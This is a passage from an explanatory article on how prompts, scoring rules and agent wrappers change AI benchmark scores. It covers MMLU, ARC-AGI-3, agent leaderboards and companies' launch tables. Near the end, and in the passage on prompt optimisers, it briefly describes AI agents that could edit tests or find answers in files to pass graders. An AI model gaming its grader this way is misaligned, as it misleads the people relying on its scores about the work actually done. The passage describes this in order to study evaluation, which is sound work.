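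Suppose the correct answer to a question about embryos is C, and a model gives the word "Zygote" a 30% probability of coming next, "C" 25% and each of the other letters less. (The "Zygote" example is Hugging Face's, and the percentages are invented.) MMLU's original scoring program compares only the four letters, so it picks C and the model gets the point. The program in HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, picks the most probable token of all, which is "Zygote", so the model gets no point for the same probabilities.

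The third program, EleutherAI's harness, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text of the option. Its prompt also left out the line naming the subject. Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models, including these four:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
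| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. It also raised GPT-NeoX-20B from roughly chance level to 33%, perhaps because that model had learned some answers but couldn't connect them to letters. Hugging Face did not find a scoring rule that was clearly best. Comparing only the four letters can reveal knowledge that a model's unrestricted output doesn't show, but it also helps weak models by excluding every other response. Contributors later changed the harness to match the original code.

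### Layout and option order before 2025

The best-known measurements of prompt sensitivity come from 2023 and 2024, and the models they tested are now obsolete. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts (capitals, separators, spacing and numbering style). They tried 10 plausible layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

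A prompt layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different one. Someone who could choose the layout could therefore sometimes determine which model scored higher.

The order of the options seemed to matter too. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the text of the options in MMLU and tested ten open models. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original order and the shuffled one, which is harder than getting it right once. Every model's score fell by 5 to 15 points. This is not simply a fall in accuracy, though Sharma and Chopra, among others, cite it as one.

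Lucky guesses alone would produce a large drop on this measure. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options. Then

**right once = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4**

**right both times = k + (1 − k) ÷ 16**

The first equation gives k from the ordinary score, and the second then predicts the stricter one.

| Model | Original MMLU score | Right in both orders | Predicted from guessing alone |
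|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |

This is only a rough calculation, because real models have partial knowledge. Still, most of the drop looks like the removal of lucky guesses, and these models may have been about as accurate on the shuffled test as on the original. Falcon's extra 3.6 points are better evidence that it depended on the order of the options. One possible reason is that more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as rising numbers, which shuffling destroys.

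### Gemini, GPT-4 and the 90% mark

The most public dispute over prompts began on 6 December 2023, when Google launched Gemini. Its largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that MMLU's creators had estimated for human experts. Google's product page listed this score beside GPT-4's 86.4%.

The two companies had prompted their models differently. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 came from a prompt with five worked examples, the usual method for MMLU. Google had Gemini Ultra write 32 chains of reasoning for each question. It took the majority answer if enough chains agreed, and otherwise used the answer the model gave without any reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions. In 2024, the product page had a footnote saying that the prompting differed.

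Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives results for both models under both methods, and an appendix adds results for a plain majority vote.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Majority vote of 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Google's rule: majority vote or direct answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points below GPT-4 when both were given five examples, and 2.7 points above it when both used Google's rule. The advertised lead of 3.6 points came from comparing Gemini Ultra's score under Google's rule with GPT-4's five-example score.

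Voting over many samples helped both models, but the fallback to a direct answer added 5 points for Gemini Ultra and almost nothing for GPT-4. The fallback affects only questions where the chains disagreed, so Gemini Ultra's direct answers to those questions must have been much better than its voted ones. This may have been a real property of the model, but Google developed the fallback rule, and readers who saw only the headline could not tell how much of the lead depended on it. The Decoder called the launch message "somewhat misleading".

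Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, replied six days after the launch with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023). The paper describes how Microsoft researchers adapted Medprompt, a method they had built for medical exams. The original *Medprompt* selects worked examples similar to the question, adds reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for those examples, and asks the question several times with the answer options shuffled, so that a bias toward one position cancels out.

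Medprompt raised GPT-4's score from 86.4% to 89.1% with five calls per question, and to 89.56% with 20, still about half a point below Google's figure of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra. The researchers then created Medprompt+ by adding a set of simpler prompts and a procedure that used GPT-4 to help determine how to combine the answers. Medprompt+ scored 90.10%, a lead of about eight questions on a test of nearly 14,000.

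Microsoft reported that the work, which also covered several other benchmarks, took "just a couple of days". Without any change to the model, GPT-4's MMLU score rose by 3.7 points, slightly more than the lead Google had advertised. Medprompt+ also relied on token probabilities that OpenAI's public service did not yet provide, so ordinary customers could not reproduce the record at the time.

Medprompt soon lost much of its value. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, without any such prompting, outperformed GPT-4 using Medprompt on medical questions, and that worked examples made o1-preview perform worse.

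### Unstable models or crude grading

Some of the early sensitivity may have come from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. They scored most answers twice, once with a traditional rule and once with another language model that judged whether the answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy under the traditional rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the other model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

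Some of the improvement, however, may come from letting the model write out its answer rather than from less strict grading. On multiple-choice tests, the traditional rule compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge graded a written answer. Either way, the result casts doubt on the largest of the older figures, since Sclar and colleagues also mostly compared probabilities. A model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, where the traditional rule accepts equivalent mathematical expressions, rankings were equally stable under both kinds of grading.

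Average scores can also stay stable across prompts while individual answers change. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond and found that the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 prompts on only 52% of them. The changes in each direction largely cancelled out in the total score. This variation matters little for a leaderboard but could be a serious problem for someone who needs one correct answer.

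Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Brittlebench* and reached a less reassuring conclusion. They altered the questions in several benchmarks without changing their meaning. The changes included typos, missing minor words, stray quotation marks and rewording. The table shows the largest drop in score within each of two groups of these changes, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

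| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |

When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. A single alteration also changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though that includes cases where only two closely matched models swapped places.

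These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions, while the largest drops in *Brittlebench* came from damaging the questions. Both studies found that rewording had little effect on most models. GPT-5 was an exception, but its reasoning was set to the minimum. Sensitivity to typos is a problem for users who type carelessly, but it gives developers little room to game a standard benchmark, because the questions are already cleanly written.

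Newer models also seem less sensitive to wording. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in two equivalent wordings. Requiring GPT-5.5 to solve both versions lowered its accuracy by only 0.76%, while GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more. Lucky guesses matter less here than in MMLU, because models answer with a number instead of choosing from four options.

Results on interactive tests are less clear. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tried four prompts on a small set of problems and found that a different one worked best for each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and o3. The paper calls the differences modest, but Claude 4 Sonnet's average score ranged from 0.06 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the prompt. With so few problems and such variable results, much of that range could be due to chance.

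### Letting a model write the prompt

Developers can now automate prompt tuning. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A program first runs a simple prompt on a set of training items. A language model then reads the failures and proposes revised prompts. The program tries these on separate validation items, keeps the best and repeats the cycle, up to three times in that paper. It runs only the final prompt on the test items.

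Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) applied two such optimisers to seven HELM benchmarks in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. Using the best prompt for each of six models raised their average accuracy by about 6 points and changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% when each model had its best prompt.

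Nearly all of the gain came from asking the models to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% |
| Same instructions in a new layout | 61.4% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| With automatic optimisation as well | 66.3% |

This also explains why o3-mini, which reasons by default, gained only 2.3 points, while the small Qwen3 4B gained 12.6. The standard prompt had mostly lowered the scores of models that didn't reason unless asked. Asking for reasoning is elicitation because the same instruction helps on many kinds of task.

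Aali and colleagues state that the optimisers never saw the test questions, but the sizes of two practice sets raise some doubt. They list 448 practice questions and 446 test questions for GPQA, which has no separate practice set, and 308 of each for MedBullets, a medical test. The practice and test questions for these benchmarks may therefore overlap. If they do, the optimisers gained surprisingly little from it.

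Prompt optimisation can raise scores more on tasks where the standard prompt suits a model badly. On the 559 chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), an optimiser called GEPA improved the average accuracy of six out of eight models. Prompt optimisation also moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite above two models that had started ahead of it.

Better models are also better at optimising prompts. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) had models improve a prompt for PUPA, a benchmark that rewards good answers but penalises leaks of private information. GPT-5's prompt scored 93.1% when the model was given separate marks for quality and leakage, but 85.3% when it was given only the combined mark. Claude Opus 4.6's prompt scored 93.3% with only the combined mark, apparently because the model worked out from individual outputs how to balance the two aims. This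 ability is useful when the benchmark rewards what users want, but such a capable optimiser might also find flaws in the grader.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt's advantage on one benchmark often fails to carry over to another benchmark or to a different model. A prompt tuned for a different model can even lower a model's score. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 50.7 to 52.3 out of 100 with a prompt tuned for it, but fell to 23.6 with one tuned for Gemini.

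A prompt also can't easily give a model an ability it lacks. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points on the unfamiliar programming languages that Sharma and Chopra tested.

### The same prompt for every model, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same prompt. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with simple, standard prompts because developers' own MMLU scores had become hard to compare. With a common prompt, no developer can gain by putting more effort into prompting than its rivals. The leaderboard also publishes every prompt and answer, so outsiders can check how a model got its score.

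In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong test for a company choosing a model, because the company will tune its prompt and needs to know how well each model works afterwards. They optimised prompts for five chat models from 2024 on eight tasks, five of them from the software company SAP. The models' rankings before and after optimisation had an average correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

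The correlation probably makes the effect look larger than it is. With five models of similar ability, small random changes can reorder the whole ranking, and the researchers did not repeat the optimisation to see how much its results varied. On a task of sorting user requests, which the models already did well, the order barely changed. But the basic argument holds even if the figure is unreliable, because a common prompt will suit some models better than others, as Sclar and colleagues found with layouts.

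Testing every model with the same prompt shows how they compare when people use them in that particular way. This suits a public leaderboard or a study of progress over time, especially if the evaluator tries several ordinary prompts and reports the range. Testing each model with its own best prompt shows how well it could do if somebody worked on the prompt. This is fair only if every model gets the same budget for tuning and the final test uses items that played no part in it.

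Product launches often meet neither standard. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 took rivals' coding scores from the rivals' own publications instead of rerunning the tests. Each score therefore reflects its developer's choice of prompt and amount of tuning. But a company that reruns the tests itself has little reason to look hard for the prompt that suits a competitor's model.

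Disclosure helps, especially when customers can use the same set-up. Anthropic's "think" tool gives a model a place to write down its reasoning between actions. When Anthropic tested the tool on the agent benchmark τ-bench, it published a sample definition that developers could copy. A developer that reports a tuned score could also publish the full prompt, the number of versions it tried and the score with a plain prompt.

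## Wrappers that raise a score without changing the model

A prompt is one part of a wrapper, the software that connects a model to a test. By itself, a language model takes in text, returns text and keeps no memory of the exchange. When the task is to fix a bug or book a flight, the wrapper calls the model many times, carries out the actions it asks for and decides what to put in each new prompt. Most wrappers combine several of these parts:

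- tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code
- memory, which carries notes or earlier reasoning from one step to the next
- compaction, which summarises a long history when it no longer fits in the prompt
- retries after a failed attempt
- parallel attempts at the same task
- a selector, which chooses one answer from several
- hints about the task, such as a strategy that worked on similar ones

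Tools and memory give a model what a human worker would normally have. Retries, parallel attempts and selectors use extra computing to raise accuracy. Hints raise the score by giving the model some of the developer's own knowledge, so they are the most likely to stop working on other tasks.

### Repeated attempts and the selector

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that k attempts include at least one success is

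**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. But a user who needs one answer still has to choose among the five, and choosing at random brings the success rate back to 30%.

How much of the gain survives depends on the selector. Suppose the wrapper has a checker that accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. It makes up to k attempts and submits the first answer that the checker accepts. The chance that it submits a right answer is

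**p × (1 − q^k) ÷ (1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − f)**

Here q is the chance that an attempt is wrong and the checker rejects it, so the wrapper tries again. The table gives the results for five attempts at 30%.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 54% | under 1% |
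| All | 30% | 70% | 0% |

A retry strategy that works well on a coding benchmark may not help a lawyer write a memo, because software often comes with tests that can check each attempt reasonably well and legal memos don't.

These formulas also assume that all tasks are equally hard. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, it still solves only 30% after five attempts. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases, so a model that averages 30% can reach at most 83% in five attempts, unless it uses earlier attempts to improve later ones.

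Repeated attempts can also cost more per success. If each attempt costs $1 and independently has a 30% chance of success, a single attempt at every task costs $3.33 per solved task. Five parallel attempts with a perfect checker cost $6.01 per solved task, because all five run even when the first one works. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success keeps the cost at $3.33.

Without a checker, a wrapper can take a vote, as Google did with Gemini Ultra's 32 chains of reasoning. For a question with two possible answers and an odd number n of independent attempts, the chance that the majority is right is

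**Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from (n + 1) ÷ 2 to n**

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. At p = 60%, five attempts give 34.6% + 25.9% + 7.8%, or 68%. At p = 30% they give 16%, so the vote makes a weak model worse. Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. If no two wrong answers ever match, two right answers out of five are enough to win, and a model at 30% gets at least two right 47% of the time.

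### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, shows how much a wrapper can affect a score. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine more of its rules.

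ARC Prize published 25 of the games. As with its earlier grid puzzles, it split the rest into a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for its competition, with 55 games in each. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation says that ten members of the public tried each game, and that a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The slogan that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

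The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a fairly good human player:

**level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²**

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human on a level scores 25% for it. A level's score can go slightly above 100%, but a whole game's score is capped at 100%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human, because by then it could score at most 4% for that level.

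Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning, running code or simulating moves in advance. This favours wrappers that replace trial and error in the game with computation.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1% on its semi-private games. Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

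### One model, two official scores

By September 2026, ARC Prize was testing models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can leave itself notes in its visible reply, but its private reasoning is discarded after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which keep the private reasoning between moves and compact long histories. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, models get no extra tools, such as code execution, unless the published configuration includes them.

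ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, all on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
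| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at "max" and more than 80 at "low". With no reasoning effort, Astra did far better with the adapter than at full effort without it.

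Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be due to chance. The low score at "low" effort with the Standard harness is more surprising, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the wrapper keeps.

The adapter also cost less at every level. Across the public and semi-private games, ARC Prize compared 167 cases that Astra solved with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. A model without access to its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on every move, and probably wastes more moves.

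Both set-ups were expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. Human testers received less than $18 per game, based on $115 for a session of about nine games plus $5 for each game they finished. All 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. The run costs are based on retail prices, which may differ from what OpenAI spends.

The adapter contains no information about the games, and the games were hidden, so the gain can't come from hints or memorized solutions. Astra was already able to solve nearly all of them if it could remember what it had worked out. The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model manages with only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way.

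It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses as if only the model had changed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that many outlets, including the one she was writing for, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The new model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the apparent improvement and the adapter for the other 37.

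More recent models show the same split. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the following scores from December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are almost level at the top of the scale with the adapter, but 20 points apart with the Standard harness. The plainer Standard harness is now better for distinguishing these models, even if the adapter is closer to how people use them.

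### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

The second official score came out of an argument in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and OpenAI's staff didn't understand why a model that could finish Pokémon FireRed did so badly at simple puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the wrapper, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had a list of its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

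OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other compacted old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

Some reports compared the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which exaggerates the gain because the two scores come from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That 30.2% had reportedly quadrupled the previous record, so it probably came from the semi-private games. If so, OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5 relies on scores from different games as well as different wrappers.

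It is unclear whether the public games are easier or harder than the semi-private ones. The technical report describes them as easier, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the technical report's description better.

ARC Prize defended its common set-up as the fairest way to compare models. But it may have tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked memory features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two companies' models weren't tested under equivalent conditions.

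François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded by ruling out any wrapper that developers had "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use. Chollet acknowledged that this could give some companies an advantage, but thought it acceptable if companies clearly reported the settings and the cost.

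### Wrappers made for the games

It is harder to say whether the wrapper in Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is general or custom-made. On the day the benchmark launched, Symbolica, an AI company, used Claude Opus 4.6 with its own wrapper to score 36.08% on the 25 public games, at a cost of $1,005. The system finished seven games and 113 of the 182 levels. One copy of the model directs the work without touching the game, while other copies play and report back in short summaries, which keeps the history from growing too long.

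Symbolica compared this with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, at a cost of $8,900. The 0.25% matches the model's official launch score, which came from the hidden games, so the two scores come from different sets of games. The gain is still far too large for differences between the sets to explain.

Symbolica's developers said their wrapper wasn't specific to ARC-AGI-3. In lairv's *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Chollet called it "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Both may be partly right, since a general framework can include prompts written for one test. Symbolica had already used the framework on the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where it raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20.

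Before launching the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general wrappers around three public games, then tested the wrappers on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a wrapper and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let the model run Python code to search its own history. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the wrapper. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that gains from specially engineered wrappers don't carry over to unseen games.

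The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the 97.1% on TR87 as a result on a known game and the 0% on BP35 as a result on an unfamiliar one, but the technical report lists neither game among the three that the researchers built their wrapper for. Symbolica's quite different wrapper also scored 69.2% on TR87 and only 0.22% on BP35, so BP35 may simply have been too hard for Opus 4.6 with any wrapper available at the time. The two games do show that one wrapper can solve nearly all of one task and none of another, so an average gain is a poor guide to the gain on any particular task.

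Wrappers improved quickly after the launch. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had puzzled OpenAI, this wrapper scored 95.35% on the public games.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score |
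|---|---|
| Official wrapper | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' wrapper | 95.35% |

Part of the last step came from choosing the better of two runs. The team ran every game at "xhigh" effort, repeated those that scored below 80 at "max" effort, and kept the higher score for each game. This selection relies on the official score, which isn't available for a new task, so the result overstates what one pass through the wrapper would achieve. The developers could also study all 25 games in advance.

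The competition gives better evidence because entrants can't see the games that decide the result. ARC Prize awarded its first mid-season prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics card and nine hours of computing. Its agents test their guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder also compressed the model and trained some versions further, so the score isn't due to the wrapper alone.

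These results suggest that ARC Prize's early verdict was too pessimistic. A wrapper made for ARC-AGI-3 can work on ARC-AGI-3 games its developers never saw. It may still be useless for anything else. The technical report calls this "domain-specific overfitting", as opposed to overfitting to particular games.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, because the model's memory matters so much in a long game without instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more ordinary work, using nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Comparisons had been difficult until then, because only two of the nine benchmarks had published results for at least four of the chosen models with the same wrapper.

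The researchers built common software that can run any agent on hundreds of virtual machines and record every call to the model and its cost. They used it for 21,730 runs with nine models from 2025 or earlier, which cost about $40,000 in total. Some benchmarks had two wrappers, so the researchers could change the wrapper and the model separately.

Wrappers made for one benchmark usually beat a general one. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests agents on reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general wrapper was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

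The best wrapper also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with a wrapper called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Using the same wrapper for every model can therefore unintentionally favour one company. Running GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, while running Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues use this to show how much wrappers affect cost, but the two runs also used different models, whose prices and behaviour may explain some of the ninefold gap.

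On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper run matched or beat the accuracy of the most expensive one. Higher reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. Newer models may respond differently, as Astra did with the Standard harness.

For this reason, the leaderboard plots accuracy against cost instead of ranking by accuracy alone. It reports tokens as well as dollars because prices change quickly (the price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release) and a low price can make a wasteful wrapper look efficient. Dollar figures are still needed because token counts don't show price differences between models.

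The recorded runs also revealed faulty wrappers. The official wrapper for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included worked examples taken from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and threw the results out. Searching a model's training data would not have found this leak, because the answers were in the wrapper. Other faults lowered scores. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, though they might have failed some of those anyway.

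### The launches of September 2026

Developers rarely disclose this much when they release a model. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched models and published their scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%. Anyone reading these scores as a ranking would conclude that Meta had the best coding model.

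In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced where the numbers in the four companies' tables came from. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows from Anthropic's. Google copied one score for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. Reusing published figures is reasonable if the set-up is the same, but the companies only partly disclosed their set-ups, and some of the details they gave differed.

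The same model could also have very different scores depending on whose table it was in.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, a model's score differs by 23 to 27 points between the two tables, while the two models are never more than about 7 points apart in either table. The difference between tables could come from the wrapper, the tools, the budget, the version of the test or the scoring, and the tables don't show which. Suppose a new model scores 40% in the set-up behind Meta's figures. It trails Opus 5 by 10 points there, but would appear 13 points ahead if its score were listed beside Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.

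A company can produce such a table without cheating. As Marie points out, companies tend to test their own new model with the latest wrapper, the highest reasoning effort and carefully tuned settings, but use scores that others published earlier for rival models. Four companies doing this can each report an accurate score for their own model and still give buyers a false ranking.

### Telling help from flattery

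Testing models with strong wrappers is reasonable because most people use a model inside a product such as ChatGPT or Codex, which already has memory and tools. OpenAI also trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a wrapper that deletes it tests them in conditions they weren't made for. ARC Prize itself expects the most general wrapper ideas to move into the models over time. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as an outside technique and became part of OpenAI's o1.

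Chollet's objection to custom-made wrappers is about general intelligence, which matters less to a buyer. A hospital that needs help with billing codes cares whether the gain will carry over to its own records, even if the wrapper is useless for other tasks.

As with prompts, testing a wrapper on tasks its developers never saw distinguishes eliciting an ability from fitting the test. Suppose a wrapper raises a model's score from 40% to 70% on public tasks, but only from 40% to 50% on new tasks of the same kind. Roughly 10 of the 30 points reflect real improvement, and the other 20 come from fitting the wrapper to the public tasks. The new tasks should resemble the buyer's own work, since a wrapper can succeed on one benchmark's hidden games and fail everywhere else.

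A wrapper's score should be compared with that of a plain set-up on the same budget. If the wrapper makes five attempts, the plain set-up could spend the same money on higher reasoning effort or a better model. The reported cost should include failed runs and retries, because the user will pay for those too.

A score obtained with a wrapper is more useful to customers if they can use the same wrapper. Any customer could turn on the settings that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Symbolica published its code. If a developer keeps its wrapper private, or uses a selector that needs the benchmark's own scores, a more useful result for customers is that of a single attempt with the product on sale.

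## Graders that accept work that was never done

A grader for multiple-choice questions receives only a letter, so the model has little chance to interfere with the marking. Agents are harder to grade because they act in the same environment where the grader checks their work. A coding agent, for example, can edit files, install software and run programs, and the grader often runs its tests on the same computer afterward. The agent may be able to change the tests or find the answers among the files. Agents also produce open-ended work, such as a patch or a flight booking, and an automatic grader can check only a few signs that the job is done.

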